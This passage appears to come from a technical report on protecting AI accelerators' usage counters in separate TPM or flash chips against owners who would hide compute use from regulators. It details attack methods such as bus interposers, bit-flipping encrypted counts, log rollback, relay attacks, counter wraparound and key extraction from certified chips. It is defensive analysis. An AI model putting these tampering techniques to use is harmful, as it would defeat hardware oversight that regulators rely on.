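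A TPM normally counts failed password attempts and locks itself after too many, so an owner could deliberately send wrong passwords to make the counter unavailable. The Trusted Computing Group mentions an attribute that exempts a slot from this lockout. Using that attribute makes sense here because nobody can guess a random 256-bit password.

### Why encryption alone does not protect the count

A TPM session can also encrypt part of each message. This feature, called parameter encryption, hides data such as disk keys from someone sniffing the bus. The count isn't secret but must arrive unchanged, so it needs an HMAC instead.

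Encryption without an HMAC would not stop the accelerator's owner from changing a message to a value of their choice. EVE encrypts its messages with AES, a standard cipher, in CFB mode, where flipping a bit of a short encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. The numbers 1,500 and 1,000 differ in five bits in binary. An owner who knows from the log that the TPM is sending 1,500 can flip those five bits on the wire without knowing the key, and the accelerator will decrypt the message to 1,000. TPM sessions do supply an HMAC alongside the encryption, but it helps only if the accelerator checks it, and some of the software Boone examined did not.

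Linux makes the same distinction. According to *TPM Security* in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel protects each of its TPM operations with an HMAC but adds encryption only when it stores or retrieves keys or gets random numbers from the TPM. An accelerator would need encryption at least once, when the factory sends the password *p* to the TPM.

### One protected increment

Suppose the log and the counter both stand at 1,500 and the accelerator is about to record the coming hour of work. It proceeds in this order:

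1. It reads the counter with a new nonce, checks the HMAC on the reply, and compares the count with the one in its signed log.
2. It sends a protected increment command and checks the HMAC on the result code.
3. It reads the counter again with another new nonce. The count must be 1,501.
4. It adds the entry to the log, signs the new log head together with 1,501, and writes both to storage.
5. It reads the stored log back and only then allows itself another hour of work.

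| Check | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| HMAC on each reply | A reading that the owner changed from 1,500 to 1,000 |
| New nonce in each command | A genuine reply that the owner recorded at 1,000 |
| First reading matches the log | An old log, or increments that someone else sent |
| HMAC on the increment's result | An increment that never reached the TPM |
| Second reading is exactly one higher | A worn or faulty counter that reports success without counting |
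| Log is in storage before work starts | An hour of work with no entry |

The HMAC on the result code already proves that the TPM received and processed the increment, so the second reading mainly guards against faults inside the TPM. It adds little overhead, and Herbert's worn flash memory showed that software can report a write as successful when it never happened. While the accelerator keeps running, it can skip the first reading and use the last count it verified. The first reading matters most at boot, when the only record of the last count is in storage that the owner can overwrite.

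If the reply to an increment gets lost, the accelerator has to read the counter before it tries again. It needs a new session for the read, because the TPM may have switched to a nonce that the accelerator doesn't have, and the next command in the old session would then fail.

An interposer could also hold back an increment command, wait for the accelerator to give up and start a new session, and then deliver the old command. The TPM might accept it if the old session were still open. The counter would then be one ahead of the log, and the only harm would be that the accelerator counts an extra hour of use against the owner. The accelerator can prevent most cases by closing the old session before starting a new one.

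### What the accelerator keeps when the power is off

Sessions end when the power goes off, so the accelerator has to identify its TPM again at every boot. Without stored information about the TPM, it would have to accept any TPM that responded. It can keep either a hash of the TPM's public key or a secret that both chips store.

| | Hash of the TPM's public key | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| What the accelerator must prevent | Changing the hash | Reading the secret |
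| What the owner gains by reading it | Nothing | The ability to imitate either chip |
| Can the TPM recognise the accelerator? | No | Yes |
| Work needed to start a session | A slow public-key operation | A few fast hash operations |

A participant in *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key*, a mailing list thread about the Linux system manager systemd, thought a secret fused into the processor would be ideal but said TPMs have no feature for using one from the moment the processor starts. The participant added that phone manufacturers solve this by permanently pairing the processor with its secure element.

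The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 guidance comes close with a "Host Secret", which is unique to each computer and which only trusted software can read. At setup, the computer sends this secret to the TPM in an encrypted salted session, and it becomes the password of an NV slot. At later boots, the computer can start a "bind" session, in which both ends derive the key from that password and the two nonces:

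*K = KDF(p ‖ N_T ‖ N_A)*

The session needs no public-key operation, so it starts faster. The design also protects against a thief who moves the TPM to another computer. That computer doesn't have the Host Secret, so it can't unlock the data even if the thief knows every measurement the original computer sent.

Only the factory should set up an accelerator's counter, although this guidance lets trusted software recreate a missing slot even after the computer has left the factory. The accelerator should also derive a separate value from the Host Secret for each of the secret's two purposes, as the guidance recommends, to limit the damage if one leaks. The sample programs use the secret directly for both.

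### When the owner extracts the secret

If the owner can read the shared secret *p* out of the accelerator, even an uncompromised TPM doesn't help, because the owner can compute the key of every bind session from *p* and the nonces on the bus. A small computer attached to the bus could then respond in place of the TPM and return any count the owner chose, with a valid HMAC.

The owner could then suppress increments and restore an older log, just as on an unprotected bus, and the accelerator's checks would all pass. Once the owner reconnected the real TPM, an auditor would find that its signed reading matched the restored log.

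A salted session limits the damage if the owner learns *p*. Its key *K* depends on a salt that only the real TPM can decrypt, so the owner still can't forge a reply. The owner could send increments, which would add to the recorded usage and wear out the counter, but couldn't hide any work. The best arrangement therefore seems to be a stored hash of the TPM's public key together with a secret password. A bind session would save a fraction of a second at each start, which isn't worth the added risk for a counter that the accelerator uses once an hour.

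Even this arrangement fails if the owner extracts the key the accelerator uses to sign its logs. The owner could then read the true count from the TPM and sign a false log that contains it. The arrangement also fails if the owner can change the accelerator's firmware, because altered firmware could skip the checks.

The Trusted Computing Group raises a related objection to fixed secrets in its 2026 draft for data centres. An attacker who can interpose on the TPM's bus may also be able to replace the computer's early boot software, and that software can read the Host Secret. The draft instead uses DICE, a method that mixes a hash of the firmware into the device's key:

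*k = KDF(device secret ‖ H(firmware))*

An accelerator could derive its counter password from a device secret and a hash of its firmware. Altered firmware, or an older genuine version with a known flaw, would then get a different password, which the TPM would reject. This works provided that the first code to run can't be replaced and hides the device secret from everything that runs later.

However, a legitimate firmware update also changes the key, and the draft explicitly leaves the transfer of TPM objects across updates unsolved. An accelerator would need a procedure for transferring control of the counter from the old firmware to the new version. Otherwise, it could not raise its own counter after an update.

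### Fuses or chip variation

The accelerator can keep its secret in fuses, which are simple and reliable and can hold any value the factory chooses. But the fuses physically store the secret even when the chip has no power, so a well-equipped laboratory may be able to open the chip and read the secret.

The alternative is a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences. In one common type, the chip reads the state in which each SRAM cell settles at power-up. Most cells in a given chip settle the same way each time, but the pattern differs between chips of the same design. A few cells vary from one start to the next, so the chip also needs error correction data, which it can keep in ordinary storage. The key disappears when the power goes off, so there is no stored key for a laboratory to read.

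A PUF doesn't help against an owner who attacks the chip while it is running, because the key is then inside the chip, as a fused key would be. It also adds a way to fail, because the accelerator loses its key and can no longer use its counter if heat or age changes more cells than the error correction can handle.

The hash of the TPM's public key isn't secret, so it doesn't need a PUF. Fuses suit it well because nobody can restore a burned fuse, but a 256-bit hash would take up much of the space if an accelerator has only the tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits that Petrie guesses.

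A designer can avoid extra fuses for the password by deriving it from the device secret that also protects the log-signing key. That secret should be different in every accelerator, so that an owner who spends months extracting one gains control of one log rather than thousands. It would also be better for the accelerator to generate its password internally during pairing than for the factory to assign it, because a list of every accelerator's password would be worth stealing.

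### SPDM channels

TPM sessions protect commands one at a time. The Trusted Computing Group published an alternative in December 2025, *TPM Communication over SPDM Secure Session*. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry protocol that lets two components in a computer identify each other and set up an encrypted channel. Under the specification, ordinary TPM commands and replies travel inside such a channel, which keeps them confidential and protects their integrity. Intel used a comparable key exchange, SIGMA, for its SGX counters.

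SPDM's advantage for a usage counter is that both ends can prove their identity with keys. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft lets the TPM tie an object to the key that the processor used to open the channel, and refuse access to anyone without it. The accelerator could restrict its counter this way instead of relying on a password. The draft treats salted sessions as a stopgap for hardware without SPDM.

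The draft doesn't require the two chips to be paired in advance, though. The processor records the TPM's identity in its own certificate, and a separate computer, the remote verifier, determines whether the two belong together. This would suit an audit because the auditor could see which TPM had protected a log. An accelerator that starts without contacting anyone outside the data centre can't rely on a remote verifier, so it still needs its own record of the right TPM.

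Few products support the new method so far. The specification sets requirements for the TPM but not for the chip at the other end, so an accelerator's maker would have to design that half. In January 2026, the developer aidangarske (2026) was adding a first version of the new SPDM commands to TPM software, focusing on those that the Trusted Computing Group's simulator supported. wolfSSL's *Announcing SPDM Support in wolfTPM* lists two hardware TPMs that work with wolfTPM, the Nuvoton NPCT75x and the NSING NS350, and claims that no other software can encrypt bus traffic with them. wolfSSL sells this software, so the claim needs checking, but it suggests that the market is small. The announcement also describes an SPDM-only mode. If this mode makes the TPM reject every unprotected command, it would keep an owner from sending commands directly to the counter chip.

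### What protected sessions cost in Linux

Linux has used HMAC sessions on ordinary computers since version 6.10, released in 2024. The results show that these sessions add delay and that establishing trust is difficult.

The kernel starts without a trusted TPM key because, according to its documentation, supplying the endorsement key at startup would need extensive support from the boot system. The kernel therefore has the TPM create a new key from its null seed, a value that changes whenever the TPM resets, and encrypts the salts with that key. If someone resets the TPM, the sessions stop working, which reveals the reset. But an interposer present from the start could substitute its own key. The kernel publishes the name of the key it received so another program can check it against the TPM's certificate after boot. A failed check reveals the interposer, though by then it may have read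 any secret used during boot.

An accelerator with a stored hash of its TPM's public key avoids this problem. It can reject the wrong key before it sends anything.

The delay was large enough for users to notice. Ma (2024), in *significant delays when secureboot is enabled after 6.10 kernel*, reported that startup on ThinkPad laptops had risen from about 7 seconds to about 20. Ma traced this to the HMACs that the kernel had begun to require when it recorded a measurement in the TPM. Bottomley (2024), in *significant delays when secureboot is enabled since 6.10*, analysed timings that another developer, Roberto Sassu, had taken on an Infineon SLB 9670 TPM:

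| Step | Without HMAC | With HMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Load the key for the salt | – | 37 ms |
| Start the session | – | 85 ms |
| Remove the key again | – | 3 ms |
| Record the measurement | 6 ms | 24 ms |
| Total | 6 ms | about 150 ms |

Most of the delay came from opening a new session for every command. Bottomley concluded that the TPM itself was taking the time, so faster kernel code wouldn't help much but reusing a session would. Developers then changed the kernel to leave its session open, which cut Ma's startup time to 8.7 seconds (Sakkinen, 2024, *Lazy flush for the auth session*). Berger (2024), under the same title, reported a similar improvement on a virtual machine with a software TPM, where startup took 36 seconds with the original sessions, 29 with the change and 28 without HMACs.

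The kernel's developers nevertheless decided to leave the feature off by default. Sakkinen's patch *tpm* (2025), which two reviewers approved in September 2025, turned off the default for ordinary 64-bit PCs, so anyone who builds a kernel with the patch and wants the protection has to enable it. Jonathan McDowell wrote that the feature added overhead without enough benefit to justify making it the default, and Chris Fenner wrote that it needed work to provide meaningful security.

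Neither objection matters much for an accelerator's counter. A computer may record hundreds of measurements during startup, while an accelerator needs to save its log about once an hour. Adding Sassu's session times to the older timings of TPM counters gives roughly 0.3 seconds for a complete protected save with two readings and a new session, which is less than 0.01% of an hour. The figures come from different chips, but even a save ten times as slow would take less than 0.1% of an hour. Pairing at the factory also removes the weakness that limits the benefit for the kernel, which has to accept a key at startup.

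If the accelerator used the server's TPM, the kernel's sessions wouldn't protect the accelerator's counter, because they cover messages between the kernel and the TPM, and the accelerator's owner controls the kernel. The accelerator would have to run its own session with the TPM and use the kernel only to relay the protected messages.

### When the counter chip doesn't answer

An authenticated session can't guarantee that messages arrive. If they stop, the accelerator can't distinguish a cut wire from a broken counter chip or a bad solder joint, so it will respond the same way to a dishonest owner who cut the wire and an honest owner whose hardware failed.

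Under the Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft, if the computer finds that the TPM didn't receive a command as sent, it ends the session, destroys the session's secrets and disables its key for the TPM until the next restart. This protects disk keys and boot measurements, which an attacker could misuse at once. It seems unnecessarily strict for a usage counter, because one corrupted message could force a restart. The accelerator can safely open a new session and retry, as long as it does no work beyond what it has already recorded.

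An accelerator that requests its next hour early, at minute 50, has ten minutes to retry, enough for about 2,000 attempts at 0.3 seconds each. If they all fail, it can stop, work for a limited time, or carry on and report a gap.

| Response | What a dishonest owner gains | What an honest operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Nothing | Any work since the last save, and the accelerator until its repair |
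| Finish the recorded allowance, then stop | Nothing | The accelerator until its repair |
| Allow a few extra days, each marked by a fuse | A few days without detailed records | The accelerator, if the repair takes too long |
| Keep running and report a gap | Unlimited hidden use, unless the report leaves the data centre | Little, apart from having to explain the gap |

Reporting a gap is the most convenient choice for honest operators and may be reasonable during a trial period. It fails against a dishonest owner, who can repair the wire and restore the log from before the cut, erasing the records of both the gap and the work. The report is useful only if the accelerator sends it to someone outside the data centre who notices when the reports stop.

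Letting the accelerator finish its recorded allowance doesn't hide any usage, and it gives the operator up to an hour to save a training job and move it to another accelerator. Stopping immediately would disrupt the job more, with no benefit.

The amount of idle time depends on how often connections fail. If a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, 1% of them lose contact with their counter chips each year, and each repair takes three days, the operator loses 300 accelerator-days a year out of 3.65 million, or about 0.008%. The interruptions would be a bigger nuisance than the lost time. If all 10,000 accelerators work on the same job, one will drop out about twice a week, and a spare has to take its place.

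A grace period would make those failures easier to manage, but the accelerator can't track it in ordinary memory, which a restart erases. If the accelerator allowed 24 hours of work after losing contact with the counter, the owner could restart it every day and never reconnect the counter. Keeping a record of the lost contact on disk wouldn't help, since the owner could restore an older copy.

The accelerator could instead burn one fuse before each extra day. With eight fuses, it could work for at most 192 hours without its counter, or 0.4% of a five-year life. An auditor would read the fuses and count each burned one as a full day of use, so the owner would gain nothing by cutting the wire. For most data centres, the recorded allowance plus a few of these days seems the best compromise. Once all the fuses are burned, the accelerator should stop until it can reach its counter again.

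## Swapping, sharing or cloning the counter chip

An accelerator that has burned all its fuses for extra days needs a new counter chip, and a dishonest owner would want to choose the replacement. An authenticated session proves only that whatever is at the other end holds a certain key. The protection therefore depends on which keys the accelerator accepts, whether anyone has copied them, and who can make the accelerator accept a new key.

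Suppose the log and the counter both stand at 1,500, and the owner wants to restore the log from hour 1,000. The owner then needs something that reports a count of 1,000, and there are four ways to get it:

| Substitution | Does the session detect it? | What else the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| A new chip of the same model, raised to 1,000 | Yes, if the accelerator accepts only its own chip's key | A record of that key that the owner can't change |
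| An older chip, once paired with this accelerator, that stopped at 1,000 | No, if the accelerator still accepts the old key | A permanent cancellation of each old pairing |
| A link to a genuine chip elsewhere that stands at 1,000 | The accelerator detects it, but an auditor may not | A registry of which chip belongs to which accelerator |
| A small computer with the paired chip's extracted key | No | A chip that is harder to open, or a second counter chip from another maker |

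### Genuine, but not necessarily on this board

A valid certificate for the endorsement key proves that a TPM is genuine, but not that it is in the machine being checked. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno described how an attacker can exploit this and called it a cuckoo attack.

In his example, Alice wants to check her PC before she types in a secret. Malware on the PC forwards her request to the attacker's own computer, which has a genuine TPM. That TPM signs a report of approved software, its certificate passes her check, and she types her secret into the infected PC. Disconnecting the PC from the network wouldn't reliably help, because the attacker could extract the remote TPM's key in advance and give it to the malware.

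Parno wrote Alice's reasoning as rules in formal logic and derived a contradiction, in which her PC is both trusted and untrusted. He traced the fault to one rule, under which a computer's own claim to contain a TPM counts as proof:

*CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)*

Here *c* is the computer and *t* the TPM. One of his repairs requires a statement from a trusted person *p* instead:

*TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)*

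For an accelerator, the factory acts as *p* when it pairs the two chips. An auditor is in a weaker position than Alice, who could at least vouch that nobody had physically tampered with her PC.

Suppose accelerator A has run for 1,500 hours and accelerator B, in another building, for 200. When the auditor sends a request to A, the owner's network equipment forwards it to B. B returns its own log, and its counter chip signs a reading of 200. Every signature is genuine, but the auditor has examined the wrong accelerator.

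Parno considered a dedicated socket wired straight to the TPM the most secure option, but thought manufacturers unlikely to add one. Of the remedies that seemed practical at the time, he preferred labelling the computer's case with a short code computed from the TPM's public key, though a data centre's owner could move the labels between computers.

### Measuring distance by response time

A relayed reply has further to travel, so an auditor might detect it by its delay. *Catching the Cuckoo*, by Fink, Sherman and colleagues, proposed a protocol that times a TPM's signed reports to detect an impostor forwarding requests over a fast link. Parno had dismissed distance measurements for the TPMs of his day because identification took half a second or more and varied considerably. Light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM computed a signature.

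*simTPM* (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel, 2019) tested the idea under better conditions. It put a TPM on a phone's SIM card, which anyone can move to another phone, so the card needs to check which phone it is in. In the paper's timing method, the card sends a random value, the phone's boot code signs it, and the card measures the delay.

In 30 trials, genuine replies took between 563 and 894 microseconds. With a limit of 721 microseconds, 83% of them arrived in time. If the card repeats the test 30 times and requires at least 14 timely replies, a genuine phone has a 99.9997% chance of passing.

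But an attacker whose phone replies in 563 microseconds has 158 microseconds left for the relay. Light travels about 47 kilometres in that time, so even with some delay in the equipment, the phone could be in another town. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that relay attacks on this method were feasible. A TPM that takes tens of milliseconds to reply would leave far more time for a relay.

Their other method uses a key that the phone's manufacturer has certified and that only a protected part of the phone's processor can use. The card accepts boot measurements and requests only through an encrypted channel set up with this key. If the card accepts any certified key, it can verify that the phone is genuine but not which phone it is. To be bound to one phone, the card must accept only that phone's key.

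An accelerator that accepts only its paired counter chip's key does not need to measure its distance from the chip. If the owner moves the chip to another building and relays the messages, the accelerator still receives the correct count.

### Platform certificates and a registry of pairs

The auditor needs a trustworthy statement of which counter chip belongs to which accelerator, and a platform certificate can provide it. The equipment's manufacturer signs this certificate, which links a TPM's endorsement certificate to a particular machine. Parno objected that such certificates only move the problem to whoever issues them, because the issuer has to know which TPM is in which machine. A factory knows this because it solders the chip to the board.

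The chip's owner must not also issue its certificate. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to tie a customer's virtual machine to a physical server through the server's TPM, and assumes that the cloud provider issues the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. This can work for customers who trust their provider, but a regulator may want to use a usage log to check the provider itself.

Certificates also share the weakness of logs. After a chip replacement, the old platform certificate still has a valid signature, so the owner could present it with the old chip. A registry avoids this by listing only the current pairs and including the auditor's nonce in each signed answer. The accelerator's manufacturer would have to supply the first entries, because it pairs the chips, but the regulator should keep the registry. Under a treaty, each side could hold a copy and both could sign every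 change.

With a registry, the auditor can also detect the relay from A to B without measuring distances. If the registry lists 10,000 accelerators, the auditor sends each a different nonce and expects 10,000 replies, each signed with the right pair of keys. B can sign for itself but not for A, so either A reports its 1,500 hours or its reply is missing. Finding accelerators that were never registered takes other methods, such as physical inspection.

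### Keys extracted from certified chips

A registry doesn't help if the owner has copied the counter chip's private key. Researchers have several times copied private keys from chips that had passed demanding evaluations.

ROCA, a vulnerability disclosed in 2017, let an attacker with enough computing power calculate an RSA private key from the public key, without access to the chip. The attack worked because Infineon's software library had generated the keys with a hidden pattern. Affected users needed new firmware and new keys.

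TPM-Fail, a 2019 attack, exploited tiny differences in how long TPMs took to sign. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* explains that the attack needs the timings of thousands of signatures made with ECDSA, a common signature method. An accelerator's owner could collect that many by requesting signed counter readings. STMicroelectronics released certified firmware updates for its affected TPMs.

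In EUCLEAK, published in 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab recovered an ECDSA key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a website login token, by recording the electromagnetic emissions of its Infineon secure element. The attack needs a few minutes of physical access, expensive equipment and custom software. Roche found the same flaw in Infineon's TPMs and in the OPTIGA Trust M. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level, so the OPTIGA's EAL6+ rating is weak evidence that an owner couldn't extract its key. SC Media reported that Infineon confirmed a tested patch in July 2024, although to Roche's knowledge it had not yet passed certification.

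TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK both recover signing keys. An owner who recovered the chip's signing key could forge the signed readings that go to an auditor. If the chip used a separate key to decrypt the session's salt, the owner still couldn't imitate the chip to the accelerator, which is a good reason to use two keys.

A newer attack goes further by running unauthorised firmware on TROPIC01, a secure element whose maker, Tropic Square, has published most of its design. Researchers at the wallet company Ledger began examining the chip on 23 December 2025 and succeeded on 26 January 2026. Such firmware can read stored data and private keys on every production version, according to Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026). The attacker has to open the chip's package and needs laser equipment costing more than €30,000, according to Tropic Square's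 *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026).

Tropic Square recommended an interim measure for existing chips, but Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that the attack still worked consistently in under an hour. Tropic Square plans to deliver corrected chips in late 2026.

Copying keys at an hour per chip is slower than fitting identical interposers, but it may still be practical for large numbers of chips. For 10,000 accelerators, one laser would need about five years of normal working hours, and ten lasers about six months, plus the time to remove and open each counter chip. Ansari doubted that a state would edit the circuits of thousands of chips one at a time, but copying keys is easier to justify because the counter chips are cheap enough to ruin and the owner never has to open the accelerators.

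Using two counter chips of unrelated designs would make an attack harder, because the owner would have to extract keys from both. Trezor's *TROPIC01 chip vulnerability disclosure* explains that the Trezor Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys, divides its PIN protection among three chips from different manufacturers, so an attacker who breaks the TROPIC01 must still get past the other two. An accelerator could likewise increment a counter in each of two chips and work only if both returned the right value.

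### Attacking the weaker chip of a pair

An owner may not need to attack the counter chip if the chip paired with it protects its secrets less well. Ledger's *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025) shows this on an older Trezor model, the Safe 3, which combines an OPTIGA Trust M with an ordinary microcontroller. The factory gives both chips the same secret, unique to each device. The microcontroller must prove it has this secret before the OPTIGA signs a proof that the device is genuine.

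Ledger's researchers read the secret out of the microcontroller and replaced its software, and the Trezor device still passed as genuine. They also bypassed a further check of the microcontroller's software. Ledger competes with Trezor and so has an interest in such findings, but it also praised the OPTIGA as a great improvement against thieves. As with laptop TPMs, the design works against theft but failed against someone who could modify the device in advance.

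*oneKey is all it take* covers attacks on both chips of a similar device, the OneKey Mini, which pairs a microcontroller with Microchip's ATECC608A.

The accelerator may well be the weaker of the two chips, since manufacturers design it mainly for speed. Its counter password has the same role as the secret in the Safe 3, but stealing it wouldn't let an owner hide any work if the accelerator also checked the counter chip's own key. Replacing the accelerator's firmware would let the owner hide work even with that check, so a regulator would gain little from a better-certified counter chip if the accelerator's keys and firmware were easier to reach.

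### Replacing a failed chip

Counter chips also fail by accident, and a failed flash chip has already disabled at least one laptop. But if anyone could pair an accelerator with a replacement chip, an owner could break the old one on purpose and start again with a low count.

If the counter chip fails, the accelerator has only the log in ordinary storage, which the owner may have replaced with an old copy, so the last count has to come from somewhere else. The accelerator could send the regulator a signed counter reading every week. If the chip then failed, the regulator would start from the last reading and assume that the accelerator had been running ever since.

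Suppose the regulator received a reading of 1,200 hours exactly 30 days ago. An accelerator can't work more than 720 hours in 30 days, so its new total is set to 1,920, whatever the log contains. If the true total was 1,500, an honest owner loses 420 hours that the accelerator spent idle. With weekly readings, the owner would lose at most 168 hours, and the owner of a busy accelerator would lose almost nothing because it worked for most of that time.

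The replacement could then proceed as follows:

1. The owner reports the failure. The regulator finds the pair in the registry and sends the accelerator a signed order with a nonce.
2. The accelerator stops work and burns a fuse that cancels the old pairing. It then signs a confirmation containing the nonce and the number of pairing fuses it has burned.
3. If the old chip still works, it signs a final reading. If not, the regulator calculates the total from the last reading it received.
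4. A technician solders in a new chip. The regulator checks its endorsement certificate and makes sure that its key isn't already in the registry.
5. The regulator enters the new pair in the registry and signs a pairing certificate. This contains the accelerator's identity, the new chip's public key, the counter's Name and present value, the number of burned fuses and the opening total.
6. The accelerator checks the certificate, sets a new counter password over an encrypted session, and starts a log with the opening total.

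The certificate needs an opening total because nobody can write a chosen number into a TPM counter. Someone could raise a new counter to 1,920 in about three minutes, but reaching 316,000, as in the earlier example with smaller blocks of work, would take almost nine hours and use up the write budget of a TPM at the low end of the range. Instead, the accelerator calculates

*total use = opening total + (current count − starting count)*

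This method also saves fuses, because the accelerator burns only one fuse per replacement instead of a 256-bit hash for each new chip. Its permanent boot code contains the regulator's public key. The pairing certificate can stay in ordinary storage because the accelerator rejects any certificate whose fuse count doesn't match the number of fuses it has burned.

A dishonest owner could try to exploit the procedure in several ways:

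| What the owner tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Destroys the chip and restores the log from hour 1,000 | The opening total is still 1,920, because the regulator doesn't take it from the log |
| Obtains a new certificate but keeps working with the old chip | The accelerator has already cancelled the old pairing |
| Refits the old chip with its old certificate | The number of burned fuses doesn't match |
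| Pairs one new chip with two accelerators | The regulator finds the key in the registry and refuses |
| Stops sending readings, then destroys the chip months later | Every hour since the last reading counts as use |
| Steals the regulator's signing key | The owner can reset the total |

The order of the steps matters here, as it does with the log and the counter. If the regulator signed the certificate before the accelerator burned the fuse, the owner could keep using the old chip for another year and then switch to the new one, which would have no record of that year.

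Requiring two signatures, one from the regulator and one from the manufacturer, would make a stolen key less dangerous. It would also let either one keep an accelerator switched off by refusing to sign. This could be a serious objection between treaty partners, so they might agree in advance on a deadline for signing and a stock of approved spare chips at each site.

An owner who destroys a chip can still discard the log entries made since the last weekly reading, and with them the details of what the accelerator did, even though the opening total includes every hour. If each reading came with the current log head, the owner would have to produce all entries up to that point, so at most a week of detail could be lost. A second counter chip would also prevent most of this loss, because the surviving chip would still show how long the log should be.

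The regulator would need the same procedure after the discovery of a flaw like the one in TROPIC01, which is fixed by replacing the chip. It shouldn't accept a final reading from the old chip, since the owner may already have copied the key. It would have to start from the last reading it received before the attack became practical and count every hour since then as used, so honest owners could lose months of time they hadn't used. Accelerators with two different counter chips would avoid most of that loss, because the regulator could rely on the unaffected chip.

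## Counters in flash chips: what a 2026 security test found

PC makers already pair processors with counters in a separate chip, though not to record usage. Many recent PCs have a monotonic counter in the flash chip that holds their startup firmware, and it protects the processor's firmware TPM from rollback. Werling and colleagues at the Technische Universität Berlin presented the first public security analysis of these counters in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a computer security conference. They tested nine computers and five flash chips from three makers. Their study is the closest anyone has come to testing the arrangement proposed for accelerators, but it didn't cover accelerators or the counters inside discrete TPMs.

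### Why firmware TPMs came to need a flash counter

Running the TPM inside the processor saves the cost of a separate chip and keeps the TPM's commands off the board's wires. But a firmware TPM stores its encrypted state in flash on the board, where anyone with a flash programmer can copy it and restore it later.

The TPM's state includes the number of failed PIN attempts. Under Microsoft's documented defaults, the TPM locks after 32 failures and then subtracts one from the count every ten minutes. A thief who could restore the state from before the first attempt would get 32 new attempts each time. Storing a counter in ordinary flash wouldn't prevent this because a user can remove the chip and reprogram it, as the patent *Secure replay protected storage* points out.

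In 2013, Intel's *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification* described a counter that the flash chip would protect. The standards body JEDEC later adopted the design as *Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC) for Serial Flash Devices* (2021). Intel assumed an attacker who can replace the flash chip, record and replay its messages, or alter them in transit. One of Intel's examples was a licence, stored on the computer, that gives the user access to an online service. This example is much closer to the accelerator problem than the stolen laptops that most TPM protections address.

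Microsoft's hardware requirements for Windows 10 called for RPMC in consumer PCs with firmware TPMs, starting in 2019. The March 2019 edition replaced this with a general requirement for rollback protection, so manufacturers could choose another method. Only four of the nine computers in the test used RPMC.

### How RPMC works

Each RPMC flash chip has at least four 32-bit counters, and each counter has its own keys. Suppose one of them stands at 1,500:

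1. In the factory, the processor writes a 256-bit root key *R* to the flash chip and keeps a copy. The chip accepts a permanent root key only once for each counter.
2. At every power-up, the processor sends four bytes of key data, *d*, and both chips derive a session key *K* from *R* and *d*.
3. To raise the counter, the processor sends an increment command with the current value, 1,500, and an HMAC made with *K*. The flash chip checks both and moves to 1,501. Anyone who recorded the command can't reuse it, because it still contains 1,500.
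4. To read the counter, the processor sends a random 12-byte tag *t*, again with an HMAC. The flash chip returns the tag, the count *c* and an HMAC that covers both.

In the notation used earlier, where the key comes before the comma:

*K = HMAC(R, d)*

*reply to a read: t, c, HMAC(K, t ‖ c)*

The command that reads the counter is the only one with an authenticated reply. After an increment, the processor gets just a status byte, and any device on the wires can send the byte that means success. The processor therefore has to read the counter to find out whether it went up.

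RPMC also relies entirely on shared secrets, so anyone who can check one of its HMACs (which the specification calls signatures) can also forge one. An auditor would have to trust the counter value the accelerator reports, whereas a TPM can sign a reading that outsiders can verify.

### What the researchers found in the flash chips

Werling and colleagues first connected each flash chip to a small microcontroller and tested it without a computer. In some tests they briefly disturbed the flash chip's power supply to make it malfunction.

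| Maker | Chips tested | Counter wraps to zero | Reveals its session key | Returns false counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winbond | 2 | Yes, after about 4 weeks | Yes | No |
| Macronix | 2 | Yes, after about 6 weeks | No | No |
| GigaDevice | 1 | Yes, after about 6 weeks | No | Yes |

The counters wrapped to zero without any disturbance when incremented past 4,294,967,295, the highest value that fits in 32 bits. The RPMC standard doesn't define what should happen when a counter reaches its maximum. JEDEC's standard for eMMC storage requires a similar counter to refuse further increments.

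Macronix confirmed the behaviour but considered it impractical to exploit, calculating that it would take about 680 years to reach the maximum. That figure matches one increment every five seconds, the shortest update interval a chip can specify under Intel's design. But the chips evidently accepted increments far faster, since a full cycle in four weeks works out at almost 1,800 a second.

Macronix's estimate is reasonable as long as only a well-behaved processor can raise the counter. An attacker needs a valid HMAC for every increment, and the researchers extracted keys from Winbond's chips but not from Macronix's. With an extracted key, an accelerator's owner could apparently take the flash chip off the board, run its counter past zero to 1,000 and solder it back. The log from hour 1,000 would then match a genuine counter, and there would be no interposer for an inspector to find. Werling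 and colleagues considered the wrap a minor problem for firmware TPMs because each reuse of an old state would require another full cycle, but an accelerator's owner might need only one cycle, just before an audit.

In the same test, each chip survived about 4.3 billion increments, because a counter has to go through every value before it wraps. That is roughly 3,000 times the 1.4 million writes at the top of the range usually quoted for TPMs. Intel expected flash memory to survive only 100,000 erase cycles, so the chips must spread each count over many memory cells. An accelerator that saved every five seconds for five years would use less than 1% of the counter's range. The test didn't cover whether such a worn chip would still hold its value after months without power, or at the temperatures found near an accelerator.

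Winbond's fault is the most serious. When the researchers disturbed the power while the chip was deriving a session key, it sometimes returned that key in its next status reply, even if the command that started the derivation had no valid HMAC. Under Intel's specification, nobody should be able to read the session key from outside. With practice, the researchers could extract it in about a second. They found the fault in both Winbond chips and in a third inside a commercially available laptop, so they attribute it to Winbond's RPMC design and expect it in the company's other RPMC chips.

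Winbond has more than a quarter of the market for this type of flash. It lists AI servers among the target applications of its W25R-JV series, which includes one of the chips that failed. A designer looking for an RPMC chip could easily choose that one, though this doesn't show that any accelerator uses it as a counter.

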